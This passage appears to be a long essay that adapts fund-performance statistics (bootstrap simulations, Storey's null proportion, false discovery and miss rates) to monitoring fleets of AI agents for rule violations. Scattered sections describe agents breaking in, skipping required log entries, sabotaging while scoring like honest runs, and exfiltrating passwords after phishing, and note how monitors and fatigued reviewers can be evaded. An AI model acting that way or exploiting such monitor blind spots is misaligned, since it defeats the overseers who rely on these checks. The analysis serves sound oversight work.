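The Fama-French method had the opposite fault, because it included funds with short records. A fund with 23 months of returns might appear in a simulation with only 11 of them, and so few months can produce an enormous t-statistic by chance. The best simulated funds then look so good that real skill doesn't stand out. Harvey and Liu recommend either using the same months for all funds but excluding funds with fewer than 60 months of returns, or discarding implausible t-statistics from the simulations. With these corrections, the evidence for skill is stronger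 than in one of the original studies and weaker than in the other.

### A simulated fleet of agents

For agents, the counterpart of a fund with zero alpha is a configuration whose runs get flags exactly as often as the same kind of work does across the fleet. A company can simulate a fleet made up entirely of such configurations:

1. Sort all runs by kind of task, and calculate the fleet's flag rate for each kind.
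2. For each run, decide at random whether it gets a flag, using the rate for its kind of task.
3. Add up the flags for each configuration, and record the highest total, the second highest and so on.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and compare each real total with the totals at the same rank in the simulated fleets.

*Testing the Presence of Implicit Hiring Quotas with Application to German Universities* (2021) uses the same design to look for unwritten quotas. It simulates departments by filling each position at random, at the rate for its discipline, then compares the department totals with the real ones.

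In the earlier example, 5,000 configurations complete 2,000 runs each and an ordinary one expects 10 flags. If they all do the same mix of work and flags are independent, the highest count in a simulated fleet varies like this:

| Highest count | Share of simulated fleets |
|---|---|
| 21 or fewer | 3% |
| 22 | 20% |
| 23 | 32% |
| 24 | 24% |
| 25 | 12% |
| 26 | 5% |
| 27 or more | 3% |

If every difference in the fleet were luck, the configuration with the most flags would typically have about 23, so one with 22 is unremarkable. A highest count of 27 or more would be unusual.

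The typical highest count rises slowly with the size of the fleet. *A note on the distribution of the maximum* (2009) derives a formula for the most likely maximum of many Poisson counts, and describes earlier work showing that this maximum eventually grows only about as fast as $\log n / \log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of counts. With 50,000 configurations instead of 5,000, the highest count would typically be 25 or 26. A company that adds customers therefore has to raise its threshold only slightly.

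Lower ranks can reveal a problem that the top rank doesn't:

| Rank in the fleet | Typical count | Count reached in fewer than 5% of simulated fleets |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23 | 27 |
| 10th | 20 | 22 |
| 50th | 18 | 19 |

A highest count of 22 is ordinary, but only about 0.3% of simulated fleets have a tenth-highest count of 22 or more. A real fleet with a tenth-highest count that large probably contains several configurations with a raised flag rate, even if none stands out alone. The company should choose which ranks to check before it sees the counts, because with enough ranks to choose from, one may look unusual by chance. Fama and French acknowledged that reporting many percentiles at once made their conclusions somewhat informal.

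A company can also preserve shared luck, as Fama and French did. Suppose the runs took place over 30 days, and on one of them a broken search tool gave 200 configurations an average of five extra flags each. About 14 configurations in the fleet would then reach 22 flags, while a simulation with independent flags would predict only four or five. If the company instead builds each simulated fleet by drawing 30 days at random, with replacement, and using the flag rates for each task and tool on those days, nearly two thirds of the simulated fleets will include the bad day at least once, so the cluster will look much less surprising.

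When several models attempt the same tasks, a company can resample tasks instead of days. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for leaderboards that rank AI models, including one based on the coding test SWE-bench. Each time the method draws a task, it includes every model's score on that task, so a hard task stays hard for all of them. It then estimates how often each model would finish in each place on a new set of tasks, and how much ranking the models by score inflates the winner's score.

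### Allowing for harder work

Researchers adjust a fund's return for the risks it took, and a company can adjust a configuration's flag count for the work it did. Suppose the fleet's flag rate is 0.4% for coding and 1.2% for payroll. A configuration that splits 2,000 runs equally between the two would average 16 flags, and has about a 9% chance of getting 22 or more. If all 2,000 runs were coding, it would average 8, and the chance of 22 or more would be about 1 in 30,000. The company should rank configurations by p-value instead of flag count, as the fund researchers ranked by t-statistic instead of alpha.

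Ranking by the share of runs with flags would also mislead, because configurations with few runs would dominate the top of the list. Five flags in 200 runs is a rate of 2.5%, more than twice the 1.1% rate of 22 flags in 2,000 runs. But if a company had 5,000 configurations with 200 runs each and the usual flag rate of 0.5%, about 18 of them would get five or more flags by chance.

The adjustment can hide misconduct when few configurations do a kind of work. If one configuration handles nearly all the payroll, the fleet's flag rate for payroll is mostly that configuration's own rate. Its agents could misuse bank details every day, and the simulation would treat the resulting flags as normal for payroll. To avoid this, a company could calculate each configuration's expected rate from the others, and have people read a sample of runs wherever the others have done too little of that work to give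 a reliable rate.

### Where agents differ from funds

The funds in the main sample of Kosowski and colleagues had at least five years of monthly returns, whereas many agents do one job and stop. A single run can't be resampled, so a company has to group runs into configurations, and even those may be too small. A configuration with 20 runs would average only 0.1 flags at the normal rate. In a fleet of 5,000 such configurations, about 23 would have two or more flags by chance, and more than half of simulated fleets would include one with at least three. To stand out, a configuration would need about four flags, or forty times the normal rate.

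Flags and violations are also rare yes-or-no events, while returns vary continuously. Researchers can remove a fund's alpha by subtracting it from every month's return, but they can't subtract a fraction of a flag from a run. Resampling a configuration's own record doesn't work well either. If a configuration has no violations in 2,000 runs, every resample will also have none, although a true rate as high as about 0.15% would be consistent with that record.

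The simulated fleet avoids these problems by drawing flags from assumed rates, but the results depend on those rates being right. Suppose ordinary configurations differ in ways the task categories don't capture, so their expected counts vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The highest count in an ordinary fleet would then typically be 27, and about two thirds of such fleets would have at least one configuration with 27 or more. In the simpler simulation, that share was 3%. A company that relied on the simpler simulation could investigate a customer whose work is only slightly harder than its category suggests.

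Alpha also uses an outside benchmark, the market, whereas configurations in the simulated fleet are compared only with each other. If an update made every configuration break rules twice as often and the flags doubled too, the expected count would rise from 10 to 20 and the fleet would still look ordinary. To detect the change, the company would need an outside comparison, such as the previous model's flag rate on the same tasks.

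Resampling also can't produce a kind of misconduct that isn't in the data. Records from before the first of Anthropic's four known break-ins contain no break-ins, so a fleet simulated from them would have none either. With 10,000 simulations, the first real break-in would give a p-value of 1 in 10,001, but that figure would depend only on the number of simulations. It wouldn't indicate how likely another break-in was, or whether other configurations would also break in. If the monitor didn't recognise the new behaviour, the flag counts wouldn't change and the real fleet would still match the simulated ones.

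## Can the share of ordinary agents be estimated from the data?

Every configuration in the simulated fleet is ordinary. If a tenth of the configurations in the real fleet aren't, only the other nine tenths can be lucky, so the simulation predicts too many lucky ones. The *null proportion*, written $\pi_0$, is the share of tested cases that are ordinary. An investigator doesn't know it in advance but can estimate it from the p-values without identifying the ordinary cases.

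### Counting the unremarkable cases

The p-values of ordinary cases spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05 and about half fall above 0.5. The p-values of real anomalies mostly lie near 0. Nearly all the p-values in the upper part of the range therefore belong to ordinary cases, and counting them gives an estimate of how many ordinary cases there are in total.

Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, turned this idea into a formula. The investigator picks a cut-off $\lambda$ and counts the p-values above it, $W(\lambda)$. If $M$ cases include $\pi_0 M$ ordinary ones, about $\pi_0 M (1 - \lambda)$ p-values should lie above the cut-off, which gives the estimate

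$$\hat{\pi}_0 = \frac{W(\lambda)}{M(1 - \lambda)}$$

Suppose 800 of 2,000 p-values are above 0.5. About another 800 ordinary cases should have p-values below 0.5, so roughly 1,600 cases are ordinary and $\pi_0$ is about 80%. The other 400 or so are anomalies, although the calculation doesn't identify which cases they are.

The investigator can also use the estimate to predict the number of false alarms. If the investigator flags every case with a p-value of 0.01 or less, about 16 of the 1,600 ordinary cases will be flagged by chance. If 160 cases are flagged in total, the false discovery rate is about 10%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts from a target rate and in effect assumes that $\pi_0$ is 100%. With Storey's estimate, a target of $\alpha$ flags the same cases as Benjamini-Hochberg would with a target of $\alpha/\hat{\pi}_0$. If the estimate is 80%, a target of 10% therefore becomes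 12.5%.

Some anomalies have p-values above the cut-off $\lambda$, and the formula counts them as ordinary cases. If an anomaly has probability $\beta$ of falling above the cut-off, it adds on average $\beta/(1-\lambda)$ of a case to the estimated number of ordinary cases. Raising the cut-off usually reduces this error, but it also leaves fewer p-values to count, which makes the estimate noisier. Storey balances the error against the noise by resampling the p-values and choosing the cut-off with the smallest estimated total error.

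### Lucky funds and skilled funds

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) used the formula in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* to estimate how many fund managers have skill. They tested whether each fund's alpha was zero after costs, using a two-sided test, so an unusually high or low alpha gives a small p-value. At a 10% level, 5% of zero-alpha funds will look skilled by luck and another 5% will look unskilled.

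In the paper's example, 75% of funds have an alpha of zero, 23% have an alpha of −3.2% a year and 2% have an alpha of +3.8% a year. In a two-sided test at the 10% level, 5.6% of all funds then look skilled. Lucky zero-alpha funds account for 75% × 5% = 3.75%, so two thirds of the funds that look skilled are false discoveries. A researcher who ignored luck would count all 5.6% as skilled, while one who assumed that every fund had an alpha of zero would subtract 5% and count only 0.6%.

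In practice the researcher doesn't know the 75%, but can estimate it from the p-values. When Barras and colleagues drew 2,076 artificial funds from this mixture, about 30% had p-values above 0.6. Dividing 30% by 0.4, the width of that range, gives 75%.

They then turned to real data on 2,076 US share funds, each with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2006:

| Group | Estimated share | Standard error | Number of funds |
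|---|---|---|---|
| Zero alpha | 75.4% | 2.5 points | 1,565 |
| Unskilled (negative alpha) | 24.0% | 2.3 points | 499 |
| Skilled (positive alpha) | 0.6% | 0.8 points | 12 |

The estimated share of skilled funds is smaller than its standard error, so there may have been none. At a 20% significance level, 170 funds (8.2%) looked skilled, with an average estimated alpha of 4.8% a year, but luck alone would have made 7.6% of funds look skilled. Another 25.8% of funds looked unskilled, and bad luck explains only 7.6 percentage points of that.

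The estimated share of skilled funds fell from 14.4% at the end of 1989 to 0.6% at the end of 2006. The bootstrap studies also found weaker evidence for skill in more recent data. Barras and colleagues then split the records into five-year periods and found skill in 2.4% of these shorter records, almost all of it among the funds with the smallest p-values. Investors could make some use of this, since a portfolio that chose funds each year, with a stricter threshold whenever luck seemed more common, beat its benchmarks by 1.45% a year.

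### Modest skill looks like no skill

The formula works well if skilled and unskilled funds nearly always have small p-values. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that most of them don't. In simulations with records as long as those of real funds, the method classed 90% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 1% a year as zero-alpha, along with 65% of funds at plus or minus 2% and about 30% at 3.5%.

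The 65% follows from a short calculation. A typical fund's returns vary by about 5% from month to month, and the market and similar factors explain about 80% of that variance. After 180 months, roughly the average record, the standard error of alpha is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2 \times 0.2}{180}} \approx 0.17\% \text{ a month}$$

If a fund's true alpha is 2% a year, or about 0.17% a month, it is only as large as the noise in the estimate. The fund's p-value will then be above 0.5 about 32.5% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.5, the formula divides that share by 0.5, so the fund counts on average as 65% of a zero-alpha fund.

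Adding more funds doesn't improve the estimate, because each new fund has the same chance of being misclassified. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare this to weighing more people on a faulty scale. Longer records improve the estimate, but slowly. In one simulated industry where most funds had alphas of plus or minus 1%, even two hundred years of returns weren't enough for an accurate estimate. In another, the method estimated that 80% of funds had an alpha of zero, when only about 6% did.

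The original results also give a reason for caution that doesn't depend on simulations. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have an alpha of zero after expenses, at least 75% must have a positive alpha before expenses. But when applied to returns before expenses, the method found positive alphas in only about 10% of funds, as one would expect if it classes most alphas of 1% as zero.

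The original researchers replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2020). They reproduced the critics' results, then showed that the bias was considerably smaller under other reasonable parameters. With data extended to 2018, they estimated a 32% chance of misclassifying a fund with a true alpha of 2%. Longer records probably explain part of the improvement. According to Maryland Smith's *Taking Another Look At A Way to Evaluate Mutual Funds* (2020), they still favour the method because it is simple and fast, while the alternatives impose much more structure on the data. But they agree that anyone using it in finance should first check how it performs on the kind of data at hand, especially in small samples.

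Even at 32%, the error is large, and low power always biases the estimate upward. The 75.4% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of zero-alpha funds than as a finding that three quarters of managers are equally good.

### "Insignificant" does not mean "false"

It is also a mistake to treat every case that fails a test as ordinary. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Of 296 published factors that were supposed to predict share returns, they counted 158 as false discoveries for failing a Bonferroni test. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, objects that a strict test misses many real effects. He simulated Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own statistical model and found that some factors with true returns of 0.75% a month or more would fail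 the test, and that only 9% of factors with a t-statistic above 2 were false.

Chen also estimated the share of false findings with a version of Storey's method. He used 29,000 investment strategies that a computer had generated by combining accounting figures, with no theory behind them. If none of them worked, 5% would have t-statistics beyond 2 in either direction. Since 33% did, at most 5/33, or 15%, of those could be due to luck. Only 21.5% of the strategies had t-statistics within 0.5 of zero, compared with the 38.3% expected from luck alone. At most 21.5/38.3, or 56%, of all the strategies could therefore be null, and multiplying the two bounds gives a false discovery rate of at most 9%. This bound rose to 41% when the strategies gave larger companies more weight.

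A company that monitors agents could easily make the mistake Chen describes. In the example with 5,000 configurations, a lone bad configuration needed at least 26 flags to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A configuration with twice the normal flag rate would average 20 flags a week and reach 26 in about 11% of weeks. If the company treated every configuration with fewer than 26 flags as clean, it would miss this one in the other 89%.

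Chen's reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to agent monitoring, because many of his strategies really did predict returns. In the first section's example, where violations are rare, the same calculation would show only that at most 99% of the flags are false.

### A million runs against a rare violation

When violations are rare, estimating $\pi_0$ hardly changes which runs get flagged. If 75.4% of cases are ordinary, a 10% target loosens by about a third, to 13.3%. If 99.9% of runs are ordinary, it loosens by only 0.1%, to 10.01%. With 10 violations in 100,000 runs, the limit for a lone violation would move from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,900.

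Storey's simulations show the same pattern. In batches of 1,000 tests where only 10% of cases were ordinary, his method caught 37% of the anomalies and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure caught 7%. When 90% were ordinary, his method caught 37% and Benjamini-Hochberg caught 34%.

The estimate might still be worth having for its own sake, because $1 - \pi_0$ is the base rate of violations, which companies badly want to know. But it isn't precise enough. If a share $q$ of the p-values lies above the cut-off and the runs are independent, the standard error is

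$$\text{SE}(\hat{\pi}_0) = \frac{1}{1 - \lambda}\sqrt{\frac{q(1 - q)}{M}}$$

For the funds, with $\lambda = 0.6$, $q = 0.3$ and $M = 2{,}076$, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. For a million runs with a cut-off of 0.5, it is 0.1 points. A violation rate of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01 points, a tenth of that standard error, so the estimated share of ordinary runs would exceed 100% in about 46% of such samples. For the violation rate to equal two standard errors, a company would need 400 million runs, which would take 77 years at 100,000 runs a week.

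A lower cut-off does much better if violations nearly always get high suspicion scores. At a cut-off of 0.01, the standard error for a million runs is about 0.01 percentage points, and four million runs would be enough. The estimate is essentially the number of flags minus the expected number of false alarms. A million runs would give about 10,000 false alarms, varying by about 100 between samples, and the 100 violations would add about 90 true alarms. The company would also need to know its false positive rate almost exactly, because a rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would add 100 false alarms that would look like violations.

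Conformal p-values make $\pi_0$ harder to estimate. With 9,999 reference runs, the median reference score will differ slightly from the true median by chance. At a cut-off of 0.5, that difference alone typically shifts the estimate of $\pi_0$ by about one percentage point, which is a hundred times the violation rate in the example. Collecting more new runs doesn't reduce this error, because every p-value depends on the same reference set. Correlated runs add further error, discussed in a later section.

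The estimate also misses violations that look ordinary to the monitor. If a saboteur's runs get the same spread of scores as honest ones, the formula counts them all as ordinary. If the saboteur's runs always score in the lower half, the formula counts each one as two ordinary runs, so the estimated share of ordinary runs is higher than it would be without them.

### When p-values come from flag counts

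The p-values for configurations come from counting flags, and whole-number counts don't produce an even spread of p-values. This weakens the case for using the method on configurations, even though a larger share of them may be unusual.

In the example, an ordinary configuration gets 10 flags on average. A count of 10 has a p-value of 0.54 and a count of 11 has a p-value of 0.42, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the formula counts every configuration with 10 flags or fewer. That includes 58% of the ordinary configurations, rather than the 50% assumed in the formula, so the estimated ordinary share of an entirely ordinary fleet would be 117%. If a tenth of the configurations had twice the normal flag rate, the estimate would be 105%. The company would round this down to 100% and conclude that nothing was wrong.

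Chen, Doerge and Heyse (2014), in *Multiple testing with discrete data*, describe this problem and a way to fix it. In one of their examples, the true share of null cases was 80%, but Storey's formula returned 100%. They got 82% by giving each test a cut-off equal to one of its possible p-values and averaging the results over a range of such cut-offs. In the fleet example, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.417, the exact p-value of 11 flags, is enough. The estimate then becomes 100% for the entirely ordinary fleet and 90.2% for the fleet with one bad configuration in ten.

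The same idea works for single runs when a monitor gives many of them the same score. Breaking ties at random also does little harm here, because the aim is only to count.

Better cut-offs don't solve the problem of low power. This table gives the share of worse-than-normal configurations that the corrected formula would count as ordinary, with a normal flag rate of 0.5%:

| True flag rate | 2,000 runs each | 200 runs each | 20 runs each |
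|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times normal | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| 1.5 times normal | 20% | 76% | 95% |
| 2 times normal | 2% | 55% | 90% |

As with the funds, the estimate improves with longer records but not with more configurations. Important differences between configurations may also have little effect on their flag rates. Suppose a configuration's violation rate rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the monitor catches 90% of violations. Its flag rate rises only from 0.5% to about 0.58%, because most flags are false alarms. Even with 2,000 runs per configuration, the formula would count about two thirds of such configurations as ordinary.

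### Configurations that are better than normal

A company usually wants to know whether a configuration is worse than normal, so it will use a one-sided test, in which only high flag counts give small p-values. Barras and colleagues warn that their estimate doesn't work with such tests. A configuration with unusually few flags gets a p-value near 1, and a group of these configurations inflates the count of p-values above the cut-off. Storey could use one-sided tests in his simulations because none of his simulated cases were better than ordinary.

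In a real fleet, some configurations probably have lower flag rates than normal. Suppose 10% have twice the normal rate, 10% have half the normal rate, and 80% are ordinary. With 10 expected flags per configuration and the corrected cut-off, the formula would estimate that 97% are ordinary, because each configuration with the lower rate counts as about 1.7 ordinary ones. The company would then think that 3% of its configurations were worse than normal, when the true figure is 10%.

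Barras and colleagues avoid this by estimating $\pi_0$ from two-sided tests before counting the high and low results separately. A company can do the same for configurations with an expected count of 10 flags, because a count of two or three is unusually low, but not for those with an expected count of 0.1, where even zero is normal.

### Common breaches and comparisons

The method is more useful for mild breaches that happen often. Suppose agents skip a required log entry in 20% of runs, and nobody has time to read more than a few hundred transcripts. With 100,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, and using a reference set of 9,999 adds about one point. If a skipped entry raises the suspicion score by only one standard deviation, the formula will count about a third of the breaches as ordinary, and the estimated rate will be about 14%. That is too low, but the company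 would still learn that the problem is widespread.

The method could also help within a single situation where violations are common, such as Anthropic's security exercise with no permitted solution. With 400 runs, the standard error would be about five percentage points, small enough to clearly detect a rate like the 30% that Anthropic measured for two newer models. The monitor would have to be able to recognise the behaviour, and the company would need honest runs of the same exercise as a reference.

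Comparing two groups of runs removes some of the errors in a single estimate. Suppose a company gives the same tasks to an old model and a new one, with 500,000 runs each, and scores them with the same monitor and reference runs. A reference set that is unrepresentative by chance shifts both estimates by nearly the same amount, so most of the error cancels. If the true rate of skipped log entries rose from 5% to 6%, the estimated rise would be about 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2. A change in writing style could also raise the new model's scores, so somebody should read a sample of its runs before concluding that it skips more entries.

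*Mutual Funds Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias* adds fund characteristics to the method of Barras and colleagues. In simulations, this detects more funds with truly positive alphas, as long as the characteristics are informative. For agents, the equivalent characteristic might be whether a tool recently changed. If 5% of the configurations with a changed tool misbehave but only 0.1% of the rest do, a single estimate for the whole fleet makes the threshold too strict for the first group and slightly too loose for the second.

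## How should a missed violation be weighed against a false alarm?

The procedures described so far limit false alarms and then catch as many violations as that limit allows, but they don't limit misses. A company monitoring agents may need to do the reverse, limiting misses first and then keeping false alarms as low as possible. A missed break-in can do far more harm than an unnecessary review, which wastes a few minutes of somebody's time.

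Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, make the same complaint about research on fund managers. Investors lose out both when they hire a manager who was only lucky and when they pass over a skilled one, but the usual methods control only the first mistake.

### Counting misses when nobody knows the truth

Nobody knows which real funds are skilled, so nobody can count how many a test misses. Harvey and Liu therefore build artificial data in which they do know. They assume that a share $p_0$ of funds is skilled (so $p_0$ is one minus the null proportion $\pi_0$) and use a *double bootstrap*:

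1. Draw months at random, with replacement, and rank the funds by their t-statistics in those months.
2. Treat the top $p_0$ of funds as skilled. In the original data, give these funds the alphas they had in the random draw, and set every other fund's alpha to zero.
3. Draw months at random from this altered data, run the test, and count both kinds of error. Repeat many times.
4. Start again from step 1 with a new draw, and average the results.

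They used this to check the Fama-French method, which tests whether any funds have skill at all. A miss here means concluding that none do. The test has several versions, depending on which rank of fund the researcher looks at, and this table gives the miss rate of whichever version did best at a 5% significance level:

| Share of funds with skill | Their average alpha per year | Lowest miss rate |
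|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.2% | 95.7% |
| 2% | 10.7% | 86.9% |
| 3% | 9.8% | 47.8% |
| 5% | 8.1% | 33.6% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 13.4% |

When no fund had skill, no version of the test raised a false alarm more than 4% of the time, but the test often missed real skill. These miss rates are optimistic, because a researcher wouldn't know in advance which version would do best. Luck also accounts for part of the alpha of the top funds in a random draw, so real skill is probably smaller and harder to detect.

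Many of the misses came from including funds with short records, the problem described earlier. Once Harvey and Liu excluded funds with fewer than 60 months of returns, testing the single best fund detected skill about 96% of the time, even when only 0.5% of funds had it. In the real data, the best fund had a t-statistic of 6.8, and the exclusion lowered its p-value from 0.95 to 0.001.

### Choosing a threshold from both counts

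Harvey and Liu also worked out thresholds for 484 investment strategies from a commercial database. If 10% of the strategies really work, a t-statistic threshold of 2.4 gives a false discovery rate of 5%. An investor who would accept five misses for each false alarm should use 2.6. If none work, keeping the rate at 5% requires a threshold of 3.2, or 4.9 for a set of 18,113 computer-generated strategies.

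The right threshold therefore depends on a guess about $p_0$, but the real data can show that a guess is poor. For example, 18% of the 484 strategies pass a threshold of 2.4, which is hard to reconcile with only 10% of them working.

Analysts can also use the double bootstrap to check whether a standard procedure meets its target on a particular dataset. With 2% of strategies assumed to work and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure produced a rate of 8.6% on the first dataset and 14.3% on the second.

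A company could do something similar with its configurations. Harvey and Liu warn against their method when $p_0$ is very small and the data are noisy, because the cases at the top will then be mostly lucky ones. That describes most fleets, so it would be safer to choose the size of the problem by hand. Suppose 50 of 5,000 configurations have twice the normal flag rate, and so average 20 flags instead of 10:

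| Flags needed | False alarms | Bad configurations found | Bad configurations missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 241 | 42 | 8 | 85% |
| 18 | 71 | 35 | 15 | 67% |
| 20 | 17 | 26 | 24 | 39% |
| 22 | 3.5 | 18 | 32 | 16% |
| 24 | 0.6 | 11 | 39 | 5% |

An operator who insists on a 5% false discovery rate would miss 39 of the 50. The operator would find 24 of those 39 by investigating about 100 more configurations.

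### Two missed violations are two missed violations

Harvey and Liu measure misses with the *false omission rate*, the share of unflagged cases that the test should have flagged. Suppose five of 100 managers are skilled, and a test flags three of them and no one unskilled. Two of the 97 unflagged managers are skilled, so the rate is 2/97, or about 2%. With the same five skilled managers among 1,000, the same result gives a rate of 2/997, or about 0.2%. Harvey and Liu prefer this measure because the second result is more impressive, and its lower rate reflects that.

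Missing only two violations is more impressive in a large fleet than in a small one, but those two violations do the same harm in both. In the first section's example of 100,000 runs and 10 violations, a monitor that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 0.01%. The company could truthfully announce that 99.99% of the runs it had passed were clean. It could then halve the false omission rate by giving its agents another 100,000 trivial tasks, without preventing any violations.

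For safety, a company should track the number of missed violations and the harm they do. The false omission rate is useful for the narrower purpose of deciding how far to trust a particular run that the monitor passed.

### Why a fixed ratio of errors can mislead

Harvey and Liu's other measure is the ratio of false alarms to misses. If a false alarm costs an investor ten times as much as a miss, they suggest aiming for one false alarm per ten misses. They call the ratio a heuristic, and aiming for it can leave total costs far above the minimum.

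Suppose a review costs 50 dollars and a missed violation costs 500,000 dollars. A miss costs 10,000 times as much, so the company would aim for 10,000 false alarms per miss. Suppose also that five of the week's ten violations are so blatant that they always get the highest scores, while the other five come from careful agents whose runs score like ordinary ones.

The company can catch the five blatant violations with almost no false alarms. But it would still miss the other five, and to reach the target ratio it would have to flag a third of its other runs. Those roughly 33,000 reviews would cost about $1.7 million, find fewer than two of the remaining violations, and prevent about $830,000 in losses, so the company should stop after the first five.

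The ratio compares totals, which include misses that no practical threshold would catch. The decision should depend on the resources the next review would take and what it is likely to prevent.

Legal scholars have argued over the same mistake. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that convicting only when jurors are at least 91% sure of guilt can lead to any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell guilt from innocence and how many defendants are guilty. The 91% figure (10/11) comes from the jurist William Blackstone's statement that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many readers have taken this to mean that jurors should use that threshold, and that courts will then free ten guilty people for each innocent one they convict. The paper accepts the threshold but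 rejects the desire for a particular ratio.

### When is another review worth its cost?

For any one case, let $p$ be the probability that it is a violation, $L$ the loss that a review would prevent if it is, and $c$ the cost of the review. The review prevents an average loss of $pL$, so it is worth doing when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $50 and a missed violation costs $500,000, the cut-off is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation. If the company reviewed 10,000 runs exactly at the cut-off, about 9,999 would be false alarms. The reviews would cost $500,000, the same as the loss from the one violation they would be expected to find.

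Here is what different thresholds would cost in a week with 100,000 runs and 10 violations, using the bell-curve model from the first section and assuming that reviewers recognise every violation they read:

| False positive rate | Runs reviewed | Violations missed | Cost of reviews (dollars) | Loss from misses (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,009 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 550,000 |
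| 3.6% | 3,571 | 0.4 | 179,000 | 178,000 | 357,000 |
| 1% | 1,009 | 1.0 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.1% | 107 | 3.0 | 5,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.00005% | 1 | 9.0 | 50 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |

The second row has the lowest loss because a run exactly at its threshold has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a violation, though 99.7% of its flags are false. The bottom row has a false discovery rate of about 5%, but its loss is more than twelve times as large.

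The same rule applies to reading unflagged runs at random. With a 1% false positive rate, about one violation remains among 99,000 unflagged runs. Reading one of these runs costs 50 dollars and prevents an average loss of about 5 dollars, so it isn't worthwhile for catching violations. It may still be worthwhile for learning how many violations the monitor misses.

$L$ should include only the loss that a review can still prevent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an agent that commits at message 25 of a conversation to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 mails the stolen passwords to an attacker. A flag at message 71 would come too late to stop the theft. In the benchmark's prompt injection cases, the period from the first harmful commitment to its execution typically covered two messages. A person who reads such a run the next day can limit the damage or prevent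 a repeat, but an automatic block would have prevented more harm.

### What if nobody knows the cost of a miss?

The loss from a missed violation is hard to estimate because it ranges from nothing to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. The example assumes an average loss of $500,000. If the average were $50,000, the company should review about 740 runs a week, and if it were $5 million, about 12,200.

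But a company doesn't need to know exactly what a missed violation costs to reject a 5% false discovery rate as too strict. The least suspicious run on that list has about an 87% chance of being a violation. Refusing to spend 50 dollars checking anything less suspicious makes sense only if a missed violation costs less than about 57 dollars.

Companies can also estimate relative losses more easily than absolute ones. A run with access to customer records can do more harm than one that formats a spreadsheet, so it deserves review at a lower probability of a violation. Ranking runs by $pL$ instead of suspicion score accounts for this.

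A fixed review budget changes where the company stops, but not how it ranks runs. A team that can read only 50 runs a week, about as many as Anthropic's reviewers read, should choose the 50 with the highest $pL$.

The company can then use the cost rule to check whether its budget is too small. Under the bell-curve model, the 50th run has about a 2.4% chance of being a violation. Reading one more run would prevent an average loss of about $12,000 for $50 of work. The company should hire more reviewers if it can find qualified people.

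### Reviewers who stop looking

The cost table assumes that reviewers recognise every violation, however many false alarms they read first. In hospitals, frequent false alarms have long made staff more likely to miss real ones. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* reports that only 10–20% of clinical alarms need a response, and that staff come to assume any given alarm is harmless. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

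People also miss a larger share of targets because targets are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target, and their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people can still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. Violations are even rarer in the lowest-cost row of the cost table, where they make up only 0.3% of the runs in the queue.

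In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and better code from the agents would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments.

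A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, avoids that difficulty because the right answer was known. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In the test, which the website Hyrax describes, 1,053 people each received a request to approve a dangerous command. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because the rate was low even early on, repetition within a session explains only part of the problem. The testers were busy with coding tasks, so people whose whole job is to investigate flags may do better.

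Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer gets tired. The simulation used 125 agent actions and treated letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary request for approval. Under that weighting, the best policy with a perfect reviewer was to ask about almost everything. Turan then assumed a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and loses two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. Asking this reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when asking about 64% of actions.

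An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. These results depend on how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire, which Turan did not measure in real people.

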